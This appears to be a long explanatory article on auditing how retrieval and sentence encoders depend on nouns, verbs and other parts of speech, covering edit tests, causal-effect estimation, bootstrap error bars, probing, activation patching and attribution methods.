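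*Text2Token* (2025), a method for training text encoders, shows that a program can easily measure rarity and grammar separately. It multiplies each word's frequency in the document by its IDF, then sets the score to zero unless the word is a noun, proper noun or adjective. An auditor could use IDF and part of speech to sort every word into groups such as "frequent noun" and "rare verb" before choosing what to delete.

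Benchmark designers can impose stricter controls because they build their own data. Each item in *CompoSET* changes one element of a scene and the matching phrase in the caption, and people review every item. Its designers left out age, size, lighting and several other properties because they couldn't change them cleanly. They also test the same edit when it makes up a smaller part of the caption, which separates the effect of the kind of edit from the effect of its share of the text.

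### Averaging over the surrounding text

Researchers who study how texts affect readers face a similar problem. Posts with factual errors may also be more inflammatory than other posts, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of the tone to the errors. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate the two by splitting each text into the attribute under study and everything else. If $Y(1,r)$ is the outcome when the attribute is present in surrounding text $r$, and $Y(0,r)$ is the outcome when it is absent, the isolated causal effect is

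$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P^*}\big[Y(1,r) - Y(0,r)\big]$$

The surrounding text follows the same distribution $P^*$ whether or not the attribute is present. In the natural causal effect, by contrast, texts with and without the attribute each keep their usual surroundings.

The two can even have opposite signs. Suppose 50 captions describe clothing and 50 describe landscapes, and a search model finds the right photograph at these invented rates:

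| Captions | With a colour word | Without a colour word |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 40 captions, 50% found | 10 captions, 40% found |
| Landscapes | 10 captions, 80% found | 40 captions, 70% found |

A colour word raises the success rate by 10 points for both kinds of caption. But across all captions, the success rate is 56% with a colour word and 64% without one, because most colour words are in the clothing captions, which are harder.

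To correct this, the method weights each caption by the inverse of the probability that a caption of its kind would have its attribute value. A landscape caption with a colour word gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and a clothing caption with one gets 1/0.8, or 1.25. The weighted rates are 65% and 55%, which recovers the 10-point difference. Lin and colleagues combine such weights with a model that predicts the outcome, so the estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

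With real text, nobody can list everything that matters in the surrounding text, so the method summarises it, for example as word categories or a vector. A detailed summary predicts the outcome better, but it can also reveal whether the attribute is present. The estimated probability that it is present then approaches 0 or 1, and a few texts get very large weights. Lin and colleagues therefore also calculate how much relevant information the summary could omit before the effect might change sign.

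One test of the method used Amazon reviews with simulated numbers of "helpful" votes, so the true effects were known. The estimates moved closer to the true effects as the method adjusted for more of the relevant word categories. A test on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs was less conclusive, because every 95% confidence interval included both the clinical-trial result and zero.

An auditor of a search model can edit the captions, which keeps the surrounding text the same without weighting. The definition is still useful because it makes clear that the effect is an average over a particular set of captions. It also exposes a problem with deleting all the nouns. The method requires that any surrounding text could occur both with and without the attribute. Captions with and without adjectives are both common, but captions without nouns are so rare that natural text provides almost none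 for comparison.

### Reactions a model should and shouldn't have

A model can respond strongly to false nouns because it uses their meaning or because it responds strongly to any new word. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) measures these two reactions separately in natural-language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "I do not have any brown sugar" follows from "I do not have any sugar".

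Some edits to a sentence pair change whether the second sentence follows from the first. "There's a cat on the pc" implies "There's a cat on the machine", but changing the nouns gives "There's a cat on the tree", which doesn't imply "There's a cat on the fruit tree". Other edits preserve the implication. "There are no students yet" implies "There are no first-year students yet", just as "There are no people yet" implies "There are no women yet".

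For each kind of edit, the score is the share of cases in which the model changes its answer. The score should be close to 100% when the edit changes the right answer and close to 0% when it doesn't. The tests used more than 20,000 pairs of examples for each kind of noun edit.

| Model | Answer should change | Answer shouldn't change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.0% | 34.1% | 1 point |
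| RoBERTa-large | 61.3% | 34.3% | 27 points |
| RoBERTa-large with extra logic training | 75.4% | 27.6% | 48 points |

BERT changes its answer for about a third of the meaningful changes, but it does so almost as often when the meaning of the change is irrelevant, so the first column alone is misleading. Accuracy on standard benchmarks doesn't reliably reveal this kind of difference. The extra logic training lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on one benchmark from 93.1% to 73.8%, even though it improved both of the model's scores here.

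ACE corresponds only to the first column. A test of a search model could use false nouns as the edits that should change the ranking and synonyms as the edits that shouldn't.

### Checking estimates against human edits

Automatic edits only approximate what a person would write. CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, tests such approximations on restaurant reviews. People rewrote each review to change one aspect of the meal (the food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest. The difference between a model's outputs for the two versions is that aspect's effect on the model. An explanation method must estimate this effect without the human rewrite, and its error is the distance between its estimate and the observed difference.

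Later researchers have tried to replace the human writers. In 2023, Gat, Calderon and colleagues had a large language model rewrite the reviews. This produced good estimates but was expensive, so they also proposed a cheaper method that searches existing reviews for one that differs in the chosen aspect and matches in the others. Wu and colleagues instead trained a second network, a causal proxy model, that is easier to explain and can replace the original.

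None of this work concerns parts of speech, but the same check would work for them. For example, people could rewrite 200 captions to describe a different action, changing the grammar where necessary. If replacing the verbs automatically changed the rankings about as much as the human rewrites did, odd wording would be a less likely explanation for the automatic result.

### Error bars from paired resampling

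Even a well-controlled difference may be due to chance, because another sample of captions would have given a somewhat different result. A paired bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing new samples from the queries already tested. With 1,000 queries, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 queries at random, allowing the same query to appear more than once.
2. For each one, take its results both before and after the edit.
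3. Calculate the change in R@1 for this sample.
4. Repeat the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the changes form a 95% confidence interval.

Pairing the two results for each query makes the interval much narrower. Suppose R@1 falls from 0.60 to 0.57 because 50 queries lose first place and 20 gain it. The paired interval for the fall is about 0.014 to 0.046, which excludes zero. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of queries would give −0.013 to 0.073, which includes zero, so the fall could be chance. If a photograph supplies several queries, the tester should draw photographs instead of queries, since queries about the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together.

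Neither the audit nor *ICSVR* reports error bars, and readers can't calculate them from the published scores, which don't show how many videos had different results under the two edits being compared. In Madasu and Lal's results for 1,000 MSRVTT videos, CLIP4Clip's R@1 is 37.0 without verbs and 35.3 without function words, a difference of 17 videos. If the two edits gave different results on only those 17 videos, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. If they gave different results on 150 videos, with most of the differences cancelling out, the 95% interval for the difference in R@1 would include zero.

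### Many models and many edits

The audit's text-retrieval tables report 37 kinds of edit for 22 encoders, or 814 scores in total. If no edit had a real effect and the auditors tested each score at the usual 5% level, they should still expect about 41 significant results. Picking out the most striking scores afterwards would make false positives a bigger problem, since chance helps to produce extreme scores.

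The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 814 tests, each result would need a p-value below about 0.00006. A bootstrap with 10,000 samples can't measure a probability that small, so the tester would need many more samples or fewer tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05k/m$, where $k$ is its place in the list, and accepts all the results up to that point. When the tests are independent, it keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results at or below 5%.

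But the audit's tests aren't independent, because every encoder ranks the same candidate captions for the same queries. If those queries happen to contain unusually helpful nouns, all 22 encoders may show a large noun effect. So agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 22 separate experiments would be.

### A sample audit

The following design tests whether encoders depend more on nouns than on equally rare verbs, and whether this difference is larger than it is for BM25. All the numbers are illustrative.

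1. Choose four encoders, including at least one recent embedding model, and add BM25. Write down the two comparisons before running anything. Two comparisons for each of four encoders make eight tests, so the Bonferroni correction calls for 99.375% confidence intervals instead of 95% ones.
2. Take 4,000 photographs with five captions each. Use one caption per photograph as the query and the other 16,000 as candidates.
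3. Tag the queries by part of speech and check 200 of them by hand.
4. Calculate each word's IDF from the candidates. Keep the queries that contain a noun and a verb whose IDFs differ by no more than 0.25. Suppose that 1,000 queries qualify.
5. Make five edited versions of each query: without the noun, without the verb, without both, without one random word of another class, and with the noun replaced by a synonym of similar frequency. Have two people check the synonyms.
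6. Run every version on the same candidates. Record R@1 and, where the scores are available, the gap between the correct candidate and its closest rival.
7. Resample the queries 10,000 times, using the same samples for every encoder and for BM25.

For one encoder, the R@1 scores might look like this:

| Version of the query | Encoder | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Noun deleted | 0.48 | 0.33 |
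| Equally rare verb deleted | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Both deleted | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Random other word deleted | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Noun replaced with a synonym | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Deleting the noun lowers the encoder's R@1 by 0.12, while deleting a random other word lowers it by only 0.01, so the shorter caption alone doesn't explain the loss. Replacing the noun with a synonym lowers R@1 by 0.04, which suggests that about a third of the loss from deleting the noun comes from the change of wording.

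Deleting both the noun and the verb lowers the score by 0.24, more than the 0.19 total from deleting each one alone, so each word partly compensates for the loss of the other. The Shapley values are 0.145 for the noun and 0.095 for the verb.

Deleting the noun lowers the encoder's score by 0.05 more than deleting the verb. Suppose 90 queries succeed with the verb deleted but fail with the noun deleted, and 40 do the reverse. The corrected interval for the difference is then about 0.02 to 0.08, so this encoder depends more on nouns than on verbs of equal rarity.

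The difference for BM25 is 0.03, so the encoder's difference exceeds it by 0.02. Suppose 50 of BM25's queries succeed only without the verb and 20 only without the noun, and the two systems' results vary independently. The corrected interval for the excess is then about −0.02 to 0.06. Because this interval includes zero, the audit would not have shown that the encoder relies on nouns more than word matching does.

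A test would need about 6,300 suitable queries to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 0.02. At one suitable query for every four photographs, it would need about 25,000 of the 31,783 photographs in the full Flickr collection. The tester should search them in separate pools of 4,000, because a larger pool would make every query harder.

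## What an output change shows about the inside of the model

Replacing one verb per caption with a distant one had little effect on R@1 in the 2025 audit, and Lymperaiou and Stamou concluded that a single wrong verb isn't enough to disturb the ranking. Their conclusion is about the output. An edit test can't establish that the encoders don't represent verbs, or that they represent verbs but don't use them, because models that work differently inside can respond identically to every edit.

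### Two models that no edit can tell apart

Two toy models score a candidate against a query with one noun and one verb. Let $n$ be 1 if the candidate matches the noun and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v$ be the same for the verb. The first model calculates $a = n$ and outputs $a$. The second calculates the internal values $a = n + v$ and $b = v$, and outputs $a - b$.

| Noun matches | Verb matches | Output of first model | Second model: $a$, $b$ | Output of second model | Second model with $b$ forced to 0 |
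|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree in every row, so no edit to the query or the candidate can distinguish the two models. But if an experimenter holds $b$ at 0 inside the second model, its output changes whenever the verb matches. A candidate with the wrong noun and the right verb then ties with one that has the right noun and the wrong verb.

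The example separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | How to test it | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the verb | Edit the verb and compare the outputs | No | No |
| The model encodes the verb | Try to recover $v$ from the internal values | No | Yes |
| The model uses what it encodes | Change the internal values that carry $v$ and compare the outputs | No | Yes |

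A model could also calculate $b$ and then ignore it, in which case it would encode the verb without using it.

Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real encoder. More often, the verb probably changes the sentence vector too little to change which candidate ranks first. R@1 then stays the same even though the verb has affected every step up to the final comparison.

A changed output supports a stronger conclusion than an unchanged one. If changing a verb changes the output of a deterministic model, some trace of the change must have passed through every layer. Deleting all the verbs reduced the number of first-place rankings for the audit's encoders by an estimated 19%. Unless that drop occurred only because the sentences became shorter or ungrammatical, the encoders encode something about verbs.

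### Probing and its limit

Researchers usually test what a model encodes by probing, which means training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal vectors without changing the model. To probe for part of speech, they collect the vectors of many words, label each with the word's part of speech, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe can only use weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, so if it succeeds, the property is fairly easy to extract.

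*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied linear probes to the last layer of BERT. The probes classified words into 12 parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common class.

A probe can predict a property accurately even if the model doesn't use that property, for two reasons. First, the probe may have learned the task itself, for example by memorising which class goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave words meaningless labels, and probes could still learn to predict them better than chance. Second, the model may encode a property that its later steps don't use. For example, a probe would find $v$ in a toy model whose $b$ has no effect on anything.

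### Removing part of speech from BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested use by removing the property and checking whether BERT got worse at its original task of predicting words. If a probe relies on the direction $w$ to distinguish nouns from other words, the part of a word's vector $h$ that lies along $w$ can be subtracted:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4, 1) and $w$ is (1, 0, 1), then $h'$ is (1, 4, −1). The dot product of $w$ and $h'$ is 0, so this probe no longer gets any information from the vector. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so the researchers trained one probe after another and removed the directions each one used. They stopped when a probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common class, then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction step.

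Removing hundreds of directions could damage the vectors regardless of what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results for predicting words that were left unmasked in BERT's input, a task on which BERT normally scores about 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
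|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Where phrases begin | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Where phrases end | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT encodes phrase boundaries, but removing them from the last layer doesn't hurt word prediction, so there is no sign that the prediction step uses them. That step does use part of speech. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property hurt prediction, although six points are too few to measure a correlation well.

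#### A different order of importance

The researchers then hid each target word and broke the results down by part of speech. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns, from 46.7% to 35.0% for verbs, from 73.8% to 37.9% for adpositions, and from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners. This is almost the reverse of the edit tests, in which nouns mattered most and adpositions hardly mattered.

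The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different things. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a gap in the sentence calls for an adposition, and BERT then filled some of these gaps with nouns and verbs, in one case predicting "say" instead of "of". The audit removed the adpositions themselves from captions and kept all the other words. Predicting "of" requires knowing what kind of word comes next, while matching two captions of a photograph mostly doesn't. How much a model needs grammatical information depends on its task, so the BERT results don't carry over to a sentence encoder, even one built on BERT.

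The method can also miss information because it removes only what a linear probe can find. Later layers can sometimes recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. A small drop in performance after removal is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property.

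#### Retraining the model or rewriting the sentence

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) remove a concept from BERT's representations by training the model further. One training task penalises the network for encoding the concept, and another rewards it for keeping a related one. They then compare the predictions a classifier makes from the original representations with those it makes from the altered ones. In one case study, they test a sentiment classifier for reviews by removing information about adjectives while keeping information about other parts of speech. They report that the method can estimate a concept's true effect if the training tasks are well chosen.

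This is the closest of these methods to a part-of-speech edit, but the further training produces a different network from the one under study. Elazar and colleagues rejected similar training for that reason and because earlier work had found that it did not remove all of the information.

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) edit the text but measure the effect inside the model. They change the number or gender of a noun in a real Spanish sentence, along with the words that must agree with it. For example, "el gato negro duerme" (the black cat sleeps) might become "los gatos negros duermen" (the black cats sleep), which is also grammatical. They then measure how much the words' vectors change. This gave stable estimates of the effects of number and gender on multilingual versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

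An auditor who can read an encoder's vectors could use both parts of this design. Correcting the grammar after an edit would answer the objection about broken sentences, and measuring how far the sentence vector moves would reveal effects too small to change R@1. The measurement would still show only that the model encodes the difference, not what the model does with it.

### Causal probing of a search model

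Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, applied removal to TCT-ColBERT, a 12-layer bi-encoder retrieval model built on BERT. They tested six properties: BM25 scores, term importance, semantic similarity, named entities, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and question type. Most of the data came from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages.

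A bi-encoder never combines a query and a passage in one vector, so for each layer, Wallat and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each text, then averaged the two results and trained probes on the combined vector. To test whether the model uses a property, they removed it from one layer, let the remaining layers run as normal and measured the change in nDCG on a search benchmark.

| Property | Can a linear probe recover it? | Does removal harm retrieval? |
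|---|---|---|
| BM25 score and term importance | Yes | Yes, mostly in layers 9 and 10 |
| Question type | Yes | Yes, mostly in layers 10 and 11 |
| Named entities | Yes | Yes, in almost every layer |
| Semantic similarity | Yes | No substantial effect |
| Coreference | Yes | No substantial effect |

The researchers conclude that the model relies more on matching words than on matching meanings. That would fit the suspicion that rare words cause part of the noun effect in edit tests, since BM25 and term importance both depend on how rare a word is.

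The two negative results are less certain than the positive ones. The method removes only linear information, and a nonlinear probe for term importance did almost as well after the removal. Nonlinear probes also recovered coreference much better than linear ones, so the model may use coreference in a form that the removal left intact. A further problem for semantic similarity is that it is a relation between two texts, and averaging their vectors obscures which information came from which text. The similarity labels also came from another sentence encoder, so the test concerns similarity as that encoder measures it.

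None of the six properties is a part of speech. Named entities come closest, because names of people and places are proper nouns. Information about named entities was only partly removed, because deleting everything a probe could find would also have destroyed much of the other information in the vectors. Even this partial removal harmed retrieval, so the model likely uses the fact that a word is a name.

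### Activation patching, step by step

Removal methods show which layers carry a property. Activation patching can narrow this down to smaller parts of the model, such as a single attention head. It copies internal values from one run into another and measures how much the output changes.

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) adapted the method to search in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They studied TAS-B, a 2021 bi-encoder with six layers of 12 attention heads, to find out how it registers term frequency, the number of times a passage contains a query word. Other things being equal, a search model should score a passage higher if it contains the word more often.

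For the query "average snowfall nyc", the procedure works as follows:

1. Take a passage about snowfall in New York and make two versions of equal length. One has an extra "snowfall" at the end, and the other has a filler word, "a", in the same place.
2. Run the model on the version with the extra "snowfall". Save all the internal values and record the passage's score.
3. Run the model on the filler version and record its score.
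4. Run the filler version again, but replace one internal value, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved in step 2. Let the model finish and record the new score.
5. Repeat step 4 for every other component.

The effect of a patch is the share of the score difference that it restores:

$$\frac{\text{patched score} - \text{filler score}}{\text{extra-term score} - \text{filler score}}$$

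If the filler version scores 100, the extra-term version 104 and the patched run 103, the effect is 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it raised the score to that of the extra-term version.

Chen and colleagues did this for the top 100 passages of 100 queries. They first patched the running vector that each token carries from layer to layer, and found that information about the extra term moves from the repeated word to the special first token in the last two layers. This makes sense because TAS-B uses that token's vector to represent the whole passage.

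They then patched the 72 attention heads one at a time. Four heads, in the first four layers, restored the full difference or more. The two earliest mainly pass information between repeated occurrences of the word, so they could be counting them. No single kind of token accounts for the effect of the other two, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads combine the count with the rest of the passage. As a check, they disabled all four heads, and performance dropped considerably.

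The heads mattered a lot for the highest-ranked 10% of passages and hardly at all for the lowest-ranked 10%. They seem to strengthen a match the model has already found. Patching also doesn't neatly separate each head's contribution, because a patch in an early layer changes everything that later layers calculate from it.

#### The reproduction

van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the study and confirmed its main claim, that TAS-B tracks term frequency in a few attention heads. But they found that the original code had put the filler word in a different place from the one the paper described. With the filler in the right place, three of the four heads remained important and the fourth did not. More of the effect also came from the added word, and less from earlier occurrences of the same word.

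When the extra word came at the start of the passage instead of the end, the same three heads had a negative effect. A head's role can therefore depend on where the word is, and a test that used only one position would miss this.

Chen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, replacing every occurrence of a query word with a filler, and found no important heads. Van Marken and Petcu dropped this version as unreliable. Only 1,029 passages, about a tenth of the total, contained the chosen word, so the two passages in most pairs were identical, which made the denominator of the effect formula zero or close to it.

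In their extension, they tested whether each repetition adds less than the one before, as it does in BM25. They added the query word up to ten times and found two pairs of heads whose effects followed such a curve for up to five repetitions. However, one more repetition lowered a passage's score in about 8% of cases after one added occurrence and 39% after ten, and the researchers left these cases out of the analysis. Text that repeats a word ten times is also unlike the model's normal input, which may explain part of the pattern.

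### What a patching test of verbs would need

Neither study tests a part of speech. Chen and colleagues mention parts of speech only as a way to choose query words, for example by selecting nouns to keep words like "the" out of the test. But the method could be adapted to test where an encoder processes verbs.

The tester would need pairs of queries that differ only in the verb and have the same number of tokens, such as "a man wearing a hat" and "a man throwing a hat", so that values saved from one run could go into the same positions in the other. The candidates should include a photograph or caption matching each query, and the tester should use the gap between their scores as the outcome. Otherwise, changing the verb may not change the outcome, and there would be no difference for a patch to restore.

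Chen and colleagues started with about 6,800 queries and kept the 100 whose scores changed most, because small changes give unstable results. Choosing queries this way in a verb test would show how an encoder processes the verbs that affect its scores most, but not why the average verb has so little effect.

The same test would also need to be run on nouns of similar rarity whose replacement changes the scores by about as much, such as "scarf" in "a man wearing a scarf". If the same heads carried both changes, they would probably handle informative words in general. Heads that carried the change for many different verbs but not for nouns would be much better evidence that the encoder treats verbs as a class.

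When an edit doesn't change the output, the tester should record plain score differences, since the formula above would divide by zero. In the second toy model, suppose the noun matches and the verb doesn't, so $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0 and the output is 1. Copying only $a$ from a run where the verb matches raises the output to 2, and copying only $b$ lowers it to 0. Editing the verb can't show these separate effects of +1 and −1, because it always changes both $a$ and $b$.

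A property such as "contains a false verb" may not be confined to one head, so the tester might have to patch a direction that runs through many values. In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP so that swapping the values in one small subspace (a set of directions) would change whether it treated a text as a description, which replaces an image, or a caption, which adds to it. The original CLIP preferred the description in 49.4% of cases, which is chance level, and the trained versions did so in nearly 90%. Because the training created this arrangement, a similar result for verbs would show that CLIP can learn to keep verb information in one place, but not that the original model does.

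### Attributing a similarity score to pairs of words

Möller and colleagues' attribution method divides a similarity score among pairs of words, one from each sentence. In one late layer of the best encoder, 38% of the contributions were negative, so mismatches offset matches in the score. The largest 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but this share varied enormously between sentence pairs. Getting reliably close to the score required at least 78% of the contributions.

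The exact method requires replacing cosine similarity with a dot product and retraining the encoder, so it explains a slightly different model from the one people use. The best adjusted encoder's correlation with human ratings was 85.9, compared with 87.6 for the standard version. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a later approximate version that works on unmodified encoders and agrees fairly well with the exact one.

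In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) used a related method called BiLRP. It works backwards through the network, dividing each value among the values that produced it, until it reaches pairs of input tokens. They first tested it on a model they had trained to count the nouns two sentences share, so they knew the right answer. BiLRP's results had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the right answer, compared with 0.67 for simply comparing the token vectors.

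Vasileiou and Eberle then applied the method to 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark and added up the contributions by part of speech. For Sentence-BERT, the part-of-speech pairs that raised similarity most were noun with noun, noun with verb, and noun with the separator token that marks the end of a sentence. Verb with verb and noun with adjective also contributed considerably. They describe similarity in these models as a "bag of interactions".

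#### Agreement on nouns, disagreement on verbs

Both attribution studies agree with the edit tests that nouns matter most, and they reach this result without breaking any sentences.

But adding up contributions favours common word classes, which is the opposite of ACE's bias against edits of many words. Two captions with the audit's average mix of words form about ten pairs of nouns and one or two pairs of verbs. Even if every pair contributed equally, nouns would appear about seven times as important as verbs. Möller and colleagues count how often each combination of classes occurs among the largest contributions, and this count has a similar bias.

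Verbs look more important in the attribution studies than in the edit tests, possibly for several reasons. The benchmark sentences include news headlines and forum posts, where verbs may contribute more to the meaning than they do in captions. A contextual vector for "wearing" also contains information about the man and the hat, so the verb's attribution score may partly reflect the nouns. A verb can also raise a query's similarity to the right caption and to the closest wrong caption by the same amount. Attribution measures this increase, but R@1 doesn't change because the two captions stay in the same order.

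In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) compared the cosine similarities of sentences built with fixed structures. Some pairs shared their nouns, others their verb and others their additional phrases. Sharing the nouns that name the participants raised similarity more than sharing the verb, long descriptions of the nouns or other details. Which participant did what made little difference.

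This result agrees with the audit that nouns matter more than verbs and that swapping nouns has a weak effect. It is stronger evidence than the audit's on the second point, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on whether a better match is among the candidates. Nikolaev and Padó also used only the encoders' outputs, so a well-designed black-box test can rule out some explanations that R@1 leaves open.

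All these results concern older encoders. The newest model in Vasileiou and Eberle's study is SGPT, from 2022. It is built on a GPT-type model, so it resembles some current embedding models more than Sentence-BERT does. On biomedical sentences, its most important word pairs were mostly names of molecules, but they also included "regulated" with "of", which is unexpected given the edit tests on adpositions. Vasileiou and Eberle don't report SGPT's results by part of speech.

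### Models trained on shuffled text

A dispute about word order shows how badly researchers can misjudge what a model contains when they rely on its output score. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained language models on sentences whose words had been shuffled. After further training on benchmark tasks, these models still did well on many of them, including some designed to be difficult for models that ignore word order. They concluded that such models succeed almost entirely because they learn which words occur together.

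Unlike the bag-of-words tests, which shuffle the queries, this experiment scrambles the text from which the model learns. The models did surprisingly well on some probes for grammatical structure, even though the text they were first trained on had none. Sinha and colleagues suggested that the probes might be faulty.

*Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2022) found another explanation. The earlier work had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces, so a rare word's pieces stayed together in the right order. A model could learn from them which positions were neighbours.

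Abdou and colleagues found traces of word order even in models trained on text that had been split into tokens and then shuffled. A token's position still helps predict which words will appear there, because short and long sentences tend to contain different words and only long sentences have a 40th position. The researchers also identified language tasks that require knowledge of word order, often more than a model can learn in further training.

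The original benchmark scores still stand, but their reply undermines the inference from those scores to what the models had learned. The scores stayed high partly because the tasks required little use of word order, just as R@1 stays high after a noun swap when no candidate fits the swapped caption.

### Why black-box tests are still worth running

Anyone who can submit text and see the results can run an edit test. Many commercial embedding models are available only as online services, so their customers can't probe a layer or patch an attention head, but they can delete the verbs from 1,000 queries and check which results come back.

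Output tests also measure what users experience. Someone who searches for a man throwing a hat wants a picture of exactly that, and it doesn't help them if a layer of the encoder encodes the verb but the verb doesn't affect the ranking. A test of the whole system includes the effects of the tokenizer, the candidate set and any re-ranking, while a study of one attention head leaves most of these out. The change in ranking is therefore more relevant for deciding whether a search tool is good enough.

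Edit tests also take little enough computation to compare many models, and the audit covered 23. Chen and colleagues studied only one model, and patching each of its 72 heads for 10,000 pairs of passages takes 720,000 runs. BiLRP requires two backward passes through the network for every number in the sentence vector. With vectors of 768 numbers, this took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes for one pair of sentences.

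Looking inside a model still requires careful edits to the text. Activation patching starts from two versions of a text, and in the study of TAS-B, the researchers found either three or four important heads depending on where they put a single filler word.
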